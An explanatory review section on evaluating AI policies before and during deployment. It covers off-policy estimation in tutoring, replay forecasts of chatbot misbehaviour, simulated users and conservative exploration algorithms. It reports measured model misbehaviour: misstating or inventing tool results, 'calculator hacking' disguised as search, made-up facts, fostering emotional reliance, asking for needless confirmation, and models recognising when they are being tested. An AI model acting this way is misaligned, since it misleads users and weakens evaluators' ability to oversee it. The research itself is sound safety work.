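In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill extended the method to longer interactions and often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude in their tests. But the improvement is not reliable. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared several estimators on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With 2,500 records, a weighted form of importance sampling was off by 0.054 on average, while a weighted doubly robust estimator was off by 8.28, even though the policies it selected actually scored only about 0.12.

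An implausibly large estimated gain can be a sign that the estimate is inflated. In a Stanford course project, Bora trained a tutoring policy offline. It changed only about 11% of the old behavior, yet its estimated value rose by 60%. Bora concluded that the estimate was inflated, partly because it rose further as the policy became less random. A policy that stayed close to the recorded behavior did not show this inflation.

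### Predictions that met real students

Teaching software is a good place to check offline predictions, because it chooses among a limited set of activities and students take a test at the end. By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 controlled experiments on teaching policies learned from student data. In 21 of them a learned policy beat every baseline, in ten there was no difference, and in only one did a learned policy do worse than its baseline. But many baselines were weak. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit, at least for weaker students, 17 compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had no record of success. Only three of 15 classroom studies found that a learned policy was clearly better for students overall.

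Importance sampling helped researchers choose a successful policy for an educational game. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, researchers compared candidate policies on old records, then tested the best ones with 2,000 students. The chosen policy raised a measure of achievement by 32%, but that measure reflected progress through the game's levels, so the result doesn't show that students learned more.

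Many other teams used the records to build a simulated student and tried their policies on it. A policy can do well in such a test by exploiting the simulation's mistakes. In several experiments where the new policy showed no benefit, earlier simulations based on a single model of learning had overestimated it. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes a stricter test that simulates each policy under several models of learning and favors one that does well under most of them.

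The same researchers then used this method to choose a policy for a fractions tutor. They had records from over 1,000 pupils who had received problems in a partly random order, and from over 300 more in an earlier experiment that had found no difference between policies. The chosen policy gave the quickest problems first and skipped those whose skills a pupil seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. In a trial with 220 pupils aged about nine to eleven, pupils averaged 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the baseline.

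The team later found two likely reasons. First, the pupils differed from those in the records, and the predicted benefit was much smaller when the researchers looked at past pupils from one particular school district. Second, the new policy changed the order of the problems. In the records, pupils had usually met the "quick" problems after a lot of practice. The new policy put these problems first, and pupils took much longer to solve them. All of the models used solving times from the old records, so agreement among them did not protect against this mistake.

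### Choosing a policy for each student

Even an accurate average can lead to a poor choice for some students. In the same 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues tested this in a university probability course, where software decided whether a student should solve each of 12 problems alone, work with hints or see the full solution. They used records from 1,148 students over five semesters to choose among four policies for the 140 students in the sixth semester. Standard methods chose one policy for everybody. The researchers' method sorted past students into four groups, estimated the best policy for each group, and assigned new students to these groups using information available at the start.

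For the two larger groups, with 122 of the new students, the choice of policy made little difference. The other two groups were students who rushed from question to question and students who overused hints but still made many mistakes. On the study's scale of learning gains, these groups averaged −11.7 and −19.9 under the best policies picked by standard methods, and 24.0 and 31.7 under the policies picked for each group. They made up only 11% of the old records, so they had little influence on an overall average. They also had only 12 and six students in the test semester. For the group of six, the 95% confidence interval around −19.9 ran from −72.1 to 32.4, so it is unclear whether the standard choice harmed them.

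### Estimating what people will say about a policy

The reward used in training may be only weakly related to what participants care about. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues studied what appears to be the same group of 1,288 students. During training, the tutor earned a point whenever a student's answer was at least 80% correct. The correlation between these points and students' improvement from the first exam to the last was only 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the year. The developers could therefore have learned almost nothing about students' improvement from even an accurate estimate of the training reward.

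The researchers tried to estimate the final outcome directly. Because the outcome arrives only at the end, they trained a neural network to divide it among the earlier steps, giving similar shares to similar situations and actions, and then applied standard estimators to these shares. With importance sampling, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of four policies rose from at most 0.47 to 0.80. But this method was no better at picking the best policy. The policy it ranked first fell short of the best by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.36 for the simpler methods, a difference within the margin of error.

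The study also included four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Every two seconds, a policy adjusted the strength of the electrical stimulation. Half of the final score came from the patient's satisfaction rating, and the rest from tests of hand movement and tremor. The training reward, based on brain signals and battery use, ranked each patient's six policies quite differently from this score. The rank correlation was slightly above zero for two patients and negative for the other two.

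To check the offline estimates, the researchers tested each policy in the clinic for more than 100 minutes. Their method predicted the policies' scores and rankings better than the simpler methods, but most methods chose policies that were about equally good. The candidates were already similar because clinicians had removed any that seemed risky, and neurologists and neurosurgeons had restricted every policy to a safe range of stimulation.

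## Can replayed conversations and simulated people replace live participants?

Importance sampling fails in free conversation because a new model will almost never word a reply exactly as the old one did. A developer can avoid this problem by having the new model reply to the human messages in the old records. Another model can grade those replies, so no member of the public has to receive them. The records don't show how people would have responded to the new replies, so the developer must either do without that information or simulate the responses with software.

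### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
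2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes the instructions for a grader model for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

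The researchers tried this on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations all came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

The researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehavior for GPT-5.4, such as hateful content and lying about the results of a web search. They registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, revised them in April after making the replay more realistic, and only then looked at the real outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect.

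### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI already had a test for this, called Challenging Prompts, which uses real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The test is deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic.

The comparison of replay with Challenging Prompts covered nine categories of forbidden content over three launches, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where it predicted no change because no model had failed the test. In the other 14 cases, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. Replay therefore did better only on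 large changes, and a developer can't be sure which changes are large until after release.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with a forecast that nothing would change, which simply reuses the previous model's rates. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
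| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was closer than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. But on the score the researchers chose in advance, which averages over all 20, it did no better (p ≈ 0.66). One reason is that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the no-change forecast hard to beat.

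The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Replay also predicted that the model would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often, but this became about two and a half times as common.

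To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations. Let $r(X)$ be the real rate of a misbehavior in model $X$, and $r(X \to Y)$ the rate when $X$ answers messages from conversations with model $Y$. Then

$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X \to Y)} = \frac{r(X)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X \to Y)}.$$

The ratio $r(X)/r(X \to X)$ measures how far the test setup differs from the real product, and $r(X \to X)/r(X \to Y)$ measures how much the change in conversations matters. For GPT-5.4, the change in conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the test setup must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed that software.

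OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of model behavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and that the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. Replay can therefore miss rare failures, as a small live trial can, but a larger replay takes only more computing time, while a larger live trial exposes more people.

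The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so it can't reveal errors they make both times. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies each time, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. For some categories, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intent, and future models' reasoning may show that intent less clearly.

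Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it in a replay of that release. The researchers know of no other new misbehavior in these ChatGPT releases. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, finding it is little evidence about whether the audit would find a rare misbehavior.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Because models can behave differently when they recognize a test, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It recognized 99–100% of conventional tests, including coding problems and mathematics competitions. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

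They also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its conduct, and found them in 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. A replayed conversation gives the model few clues that it is being tested, because a real person wrote the user's side.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder when a model edits files, runs programs or sends requests over a network. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the results of each command.

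The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of employees using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They gave the model that imitated the tools a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, the results of the original commands, a database of other commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra materials, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Developers most need the test when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, but the results of the original commands help less in that case.

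### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't read a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real rates of misbehavior.

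The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is good enough to tell common problems from rare ones. They also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. In a related comparison covering three of the models, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found an average error of 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

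For six categories of problems that arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks, predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages.

### What a single reply cannot show

All of these forecasts are about the model's next reply. The next message in the record is the person's response to the old model, so it may make no sense after the new reply. Suppose someone describes a quarrel with a friend, the old model suggests an apology, and the person answers that they will call the friend tonight. If the new model blames the friend instead, the record does not show whether the person would still call.

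A grader can recognize flattery in a reply, so replay could have measured the problem with ChatGPT's April 2025 update if someone had written a grader for it. But replay can't measure how flattery changes the person who receives it, and such changes can make the forecast itself wrong. Suppose a new chatbot encourages dependence in 1% of its replies to most people and in 20% of its replies to people who already depend on it. If dependent people wrote 1% of the messages in the old records, replay predicts a rate of

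$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

If using the new chatbot for months raises their share of messages to 10%, the rate becomes 2.9%. The replay was correct for every message in the old records, but the chatbot changed what people write.

There is some evidence that such effects were modest in OpenAI's study. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The rates from messages people sent to GPT-5.4 were also within a factor of about 2.5 of those from GPT-5.2's conversations. But the two models were similar, and the researchers collected the GPT-5.4 conversations one to three weeks after its release, too soon for slow changes in people to show.

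### Replaying a person's instructions

DeepMind used replay for longer interactions in 2022. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person called the setter instructs an agent in a simulated house, for example to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. DeepMind recorded many of these five-minute sessions. For *setter-replay*, it restored the house to its original state and repeated the setter's recorded words and movements step by step while a new agent acted freely. A reward model scored the agent's progress, and the agent learned from those scores.

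The recorded setter carries on regardless of what the agent does. If the agent asks whether to fetch the white ball or the red one, it gets no answer, so it can't learn when asking is useful. It also practices only on instructions that people have already given.

The method still produced an agent that worked with real people, who judged 89% of its attempts successful in live sessions. That was about 93% of the rate for human players and significantly higher than the rate for an agent that had only learned to imitate people. Setter-replay probably suits these tasks because a request to move a tissue roll stays much the same whatever the agent does, whereas someone seeking advice about a quarrel is likely to change what they say after each reply.

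DeepMind also trained a model to imitate setters, so that an agent could practice with a partner that responds. Agents trained this way did equally well in live sessions with people. They did worse on instructions that people designed to be difficult, but equally well on an easier set.

### Language models that play the user

Most developers who need a responsive partner now use a language model to play the user. This approach spread before anyone had checked it thoroughly, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were still scarce.

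In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 problems, such as changing a flight or returning an order, to the same customer-service agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users made the agent's job easier by staying polite when it made mistakes and by giving all the details at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

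Language models' opinions were also poor substitutes for people's. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale. When one simulator was told how real users behave, its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulators also imitate some people less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the retail problems. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between simulated and real success rates averaged 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with the simulator would have missed that the agent worked less well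 for one group.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest problems. Part of this is probably an artifact, because they defined the hardest problems as those the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. Such luck doesn't explain why simulation overestimated success on moderately hard problems, where the agent succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but with only 39% of Americans. But each difficulty level had only three problems.

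### Whether simulated users react to the policy

A simulator could match people's average behavior and still respond wrongly when the policy changes, and testing a new policy depends on getting that response right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines moments in WildChat when a chatbot challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulated user based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

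This simulator pushed back more often when the chatbot seemed to be wrong. After challenges, it did so 21% of the time when a judge model considered the chatbot correct and 49% of the time when the judge did not. It sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

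The simulated user objected equally often whether or not the chatbot challenged it, so a test with it could miss the incentive to flatter that real users create. Two other simulators, based on Claude models, were about as sensitive to disagreement as real users but pushed back far too often overall. The exact figures are uncertain because language models judged all the reactions in Huang's study and chatbots did not challenge users at random.

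Developers can't yet rely on standard checks to find such faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulated user, for example by telling it to accept broken work or to favor one agent. Each of four existing sets of measures detected at most six of the faults, and none detected the favoritism. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. When up to half of a group of simulated users accepted broken work, the researchers' measures of overall behavior did no better than chance at distinguishing that group from one without the fault.

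### Training against simulated users

The practical test of simulated users is whether a policy that gets better at working with them also gets better at working with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practiced with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn.

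The assistant that practiced with the role-playing model raised its score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant that practiced with the WildChat-trained user won 58.1% of comparisons with the original. In automated tests, using a larger model as the simulated user produced a better assistant when that model was trained on WildChat, but not when it was role-playing.

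Training a simulator on real messages does not always help. In the customer-service study, UserLM-8B, which was also trained on WildChat users' messages, scored 62.0 for similarity to people, well below the best role-playing models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think it was not good enough at following the detailed instructions for each problem. A simulator may need both realistic habits and the ability to stick to a complicated goal.

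Data from real users also show only how people responded to past policies. WildChat records responses to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a simulator trained on it has to extrapolate to a policy that behaves differently. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator must stay realistic as training changes the assistant. Otherwise the assistant may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, much as an offline policy exploits errors about actions it has never tried.

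Jackson and colleagues at Cursor train Composer on live traffic partly because of this kind of error. They consider the person the hardest part to simulate, and the studies that tried to predict people's reactions support the claim that people are hard to imitate. The largest errors in OpenAI's replay came from the software instead, but that replay took the person's words from records and never had to predict a reaction.

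Still, not every test should use real people. Researchers used the WildChat-trained simulator to improve an assistant without showing anyone a half-trained version, and they needed people only to confirm the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard problems to see whether the ranking holds. With Cursor's approach, by contrast, programmers are the first to encounter any fault that the automated tests miss.

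## How can a system explore without doing much worse than the current one?

Old records and simulations can rule out many bad policies, but a system eventually has to try something on people without knowing how it will affect them. Researchers have developed methods that put a mathematical limit on how much this exploration can worsen results. Most of these methods let the system explore only while its total results stay close to what its baseline policy would have achieved.

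### A budget for exploration

The simplest setting is a *bandit* problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward of that option only. Standard bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when they know least. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time while it experiments. After every round $t$, they require

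$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the *budget* for exploration.

Suppose the baseline reply satisfies 60% of people and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the system must satisfy at least 54% on average. After 100 uses of the baseline with 60 successes, the requirement is 54, which leaves a margin of 6. Each failed trial of a new reply reduces the margin by 0.54. The system can therefore try new replies 11 times even if every trial fails, since $0.54 \times 111 = 59.94$, which is below the 60 successes so far. After that, nine more uses of the baseline, each adding 0.06 on average, offset another failed trial.

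The number 11 does not depend on the baseline's 60% success rate. If every trial of the new reply counts as a failure, $\mu_0$ cancels from both sides of the inequality, and the rule only requires the baseline to handle at least 90% of rounds. An ordinary A/B test on 10% of traffic also meets this requirement. The bandit improves on the A/B test once it has evidence that the new reply works, because each trial then uses less of the allowed loss. A reply shown to satisfy at least 54% of people, which is 90% of the baseline's rate, uses none of it, so the system can use that reply freely.

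Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

1. It computes a confidence interval for each new option's average reward.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which favors options that are either successful or little tried.
3. It computes the budget that would remain after trying that option, valuing all past and present trials of new options at the lower ends of their current intervals.
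4. It tries the option if the remaining budget is not negative. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

The algorithm counts early trials as failures at first. If later results are good, Step 3 raises the value assigned to those trials, which restores part of the exploration allowance they used and lets the algorithm explore more.

This can take a while. With the paper's simplest interval and 95% confidence, a new reply that has satisfied 80 of 100 people gets a lower bound of only 22%. The interval is that wide because its formula allows for noisier outcomes than a yes or no. An interval half as wide would be enough for yes-or-no outcomes, but its lower bound of 51% is still below the required 54%.

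### What caution costs

The usual measure of slow learning is *regret*, the reward a system loses compared with always using the best option. With $K$ new options and $n$ rounds, an ordinary algorithm's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{nKL}$, where $L$ is a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB adds at most about $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to this regret. Halving the permitted loss $\alpha$ doubles the extra regret, but over many rounds it becomes small compared with the ordinary algorithm's regret.

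A simpler approach is to use only the baseline until the budget is large enough to cover any later exploration. This multiplies the regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or about 17 in the example. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that stays within the limit must have a regret of about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, even if the limit applies only to the final total. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, the extra regret in their guarantee grows with the square of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

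The basic version assumes that the company knows the baseline's average reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which lets the best option depend on the person or request, makes the same assumption. But Wu and colleagues obtain nearly the same guarantee when the algorithm has to learn the baseline's reward too. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) recommends directly estimating the difference between a new option and the baseline, because the limit applies to that difference. In its tests, this made the system fall back on the baseline less often.

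Exploring safely is harder in longer interactions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once. For example, the old lesson plan may not work as well if a new lesson has just confused the pupil.

### Showing people two replies

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two replies they prefer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that the older safety test can fail with this kind of data. If people prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time, the developer learns how far apart the replies are, but both could be excellent or both poor. The older test requires an absolute measure of how good they are, so it may never permit enough exploration, however many comparisons people make.

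Deb and colleagues instead score each reply by its probability of beating the best one available. The best reply scores one half by definition, so the algorithm only has to estimate how far the others fall short of it. They also change what the algorithm does when the budget runs out, pairing the baseline's reply with the promising reply that would make the most informative comparison. Pairing the baseline's reply with itself would be safe, but the person's choice would be random.

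In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the researchers required the total score to stay above 95% of the baseline's. An ordinary algorithm fell to 84% and stayed below the limit for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm never fell below 99%, but it had 39% more regret than the ordinary one. Always using the baseline produced 3.5 times as much regret as the conservative algorithm. But the researchers had tuned the conservative algorithm's confidence intervals to a twentieth of the width that the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee these results.

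The limit also applies only to the better reply in each pair. This works for studying which search result people click, since a poor alternative does little damage. But someone who asks two versions of a chatbot about a medicine will read both answers, and the limit would allow one to be dangerous as long as the other was good.

### A fixed policy that gathers better data

Many products can't update a policy after every response, so Zhu and Kveton design a single fixed policy for collecting data. In their example, the baseline picks three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the new policy must keep at least 80% of the baseline's expected reward. If nobody knows how good the actions are, any one of them might be the only one that earns a reward. The new policy must therefore pick each action at least 80% as often as the baseline does, which means at least 8%, 24% and 48% of the time.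 That leaves 20% of the traffic to distribute among the actions.

Their method, called water-filling, gives this traffic to the least-used actions first. The first action gets 16 percentage points, which brings it level with the second at 24%, and the two split the last four points, so the final shares are 26%, 26% and 48%. Zhu and Kveton prove that no other policy meeting the requirement picks its rarest action more often.

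| Policy | How often it picks the three actions | Data score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10%, 30%, 60% | 10 |
| 80% baseline, 20% random | 14.7%, 30.7%, 54.7% | 6.8 |
| As much random traffic as the limit allows | 20.5%, 31.5%, 48% | 4.9 |
| Water-filling | 26%, 26%, 48% | 3.8 |

Earlier results can allow the developer to use a more informative policy. If past experiments show that every action succeeds between 50% and 70% of the time, the developer can pick all three actions equally often and still keep at least 80% of the baseline's reward. This policy gets the best possible score of 3.

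Zhu and Kveton also use the design in repeated phases, dropping clearly worse actions as results arrive. The number of policy changes grows only logarithmically with the number of interactions. If each phase is twice as long as the last, a million interactions need about 20 policies, few enough for someone to inspect each one.

The design does not account for why the baseline rarely picks an action. In the example, the share of people who receive the rarest action rises from 10% to 26%. If engineers had limited that action because they suspected it was harmful, the 80% guarantee would still hold for the average reward, but many more people would face the suspected harm.

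### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A developer with a large log can also improve a policy first and limit how far it departs from the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-tested action looks best.

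Here is an example with a threshold of 10 and three possible replies to one kind of complaint:

| Reply | Baseline's use | Times in log | Customers satisfied | SPIBB's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70 | 35 (50%) | 0% |
| B | 25% | 25 | 16 (64%) | 95% |
| C | 5% | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5% |

An ordinary method would switch entirely to C because of five customers' votes, which may reflect chance. SPIBB keeps using C 5% of the time, so it continues to collect evidence about C at the old rate. It would also keep C at 5% if C had failed all five times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can reduce the use of an action like C but never increase it. The variant did better in experiments, but only the original has a proof of safety.

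The proof concerns a policy's average reward $V$. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the goal as

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge V(\pi_{\text{baseline}}) - \zeta\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $\zeta$ is an allowance for error. The new policy can therefore be slightly worse than the baseline without breaking the guarantee. A higher threshold makes $\zeta$ smaller but leaves less room for improvement. The 2019 experiments used a threshold of 10 as a compromise. With only ten records, a reply that satisfies half of all customers has a 17% chance of having satisfied at least seven, so mistakes remain quite likely at that setting.

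Developers can use SPIBB without knowing the baseline's exact probabilities, since they can estimate them from the log, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The method requires the same situations and actions to recur, so it suits a tutoring program with a few kinds of hint. In open conversation, almost every message is new, so nearly all the counts would be zero or one. The developer would have to group similar messages and replies, and a bad grouping could hide a harmful reply among harmless ones.

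### Refusing to return a policy

*Seldonian* algorithms go further and may return no new policy at all. The developer defines a measure $g$ that is positive when a policy's behavior is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{returned policy}) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes that an algorithm return "No Solution Found" when it lacks the data to meet this requirement. The developer can then keep the baseline. An algorithm that always returns this answer is still Seldonian, so the guarantee is no evidence that an algorithm is useful.

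Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a reward model on people's judgments of which reply is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgments of which is more harmful. They then train the policy to be helpful while keeping its average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a threshold. They test the policy on prompts held back from training, and the algorithm returns no solution if the upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost is above the threshold.

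The researchers tested this on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, the algorithm was set to allow a 10% chance of returning an unsafe policy, and it never returned one. This puts a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the allowed 10%. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. In a comparison run only once, the new method met all five thresholds, while an earlier method without the final test exceeded the two strictest.

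Training and testing both used the same cost model to determine which replies were unsafe, so neither would catch a harm that the model misses. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, did rate the new method's replies less harmful than the earlier method's in 46% of 100 comparisons, though it rated them more harmful in 29%. The guarantee also limits only the average cost. If 99 replies cost −1 each and one terrible reply costs 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a threshold of zero. Finally, the guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as before, so it may fail when people find new ways to request harmful material.

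Rejecting a whole policy can discard an improvement that would have been safe to adopt in part. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) mixes the new policy with a trusted one. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at $\beta$ times the trusted policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the trusted policy gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10%, while the new policy would give them 20% and 80% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, B is capped at 20% and A stays at 20%, so after rescaling the system gives each reply half the time.

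To choose $\beta$, the method starts near the trusted policy and raises the cap in steps. At each step it reweights old records to estimate the rate of harm, and it stops before the estimate exceeds the developer's tolerance. Normally, picking the policy farthest from the trusted one that still looks safe would favor a policy whose estimated harm was too low by chance. Even so, Prinster and colleagues prove that their procedure keeps the average rate of harm at or below the tolerance plus an error term, which is small if no single record has much influence on $\beta$.

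They tested it on a language model with 14 million parameters that designed sequences for an artificial test problem. Without the cap, over 80% of its designs soon broke the problem's rules. With a moderate cap, the model broke the rules less often and found slightly better designs, because it wasted fewer attempts. These settings still allowed failure rates above 60%, which would be unacceptable for medical advice. Like Chittepu and colleagues, they assume that requests stay similar, and their guarantee holds for the average user, not for each individual.

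Checking only the final policy doesn't protect people who meet earlier versions during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm that makes small changes to a policy and learns from people's reactions. The algorithm limits each update so that the policy never loses more than half of its estimated safety margin in one step. The theorem covers every policy the algorithm tries, but it permits a chance of failure $\delta$ for each update, which adds up to $T\delta$ over $T$ updates. To keep the total at 5% over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ must be 0.00005.

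### Harm that cannot be undone

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that methods which fall back on a baseline generally assume that one step can do only limited damage and that the baseline exceeds the requirement by a known amount. In the bandit example, a failed reply falls 0.54 short of the requirement, and nine more uses of the baseline make up the shortfall. The first assumption fails where a mistake can kill a patient, because no number of later successes can make up for a death.

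Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the sum of rewards with a product. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

A system that is 99.9% safe at every step is very safe on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$.

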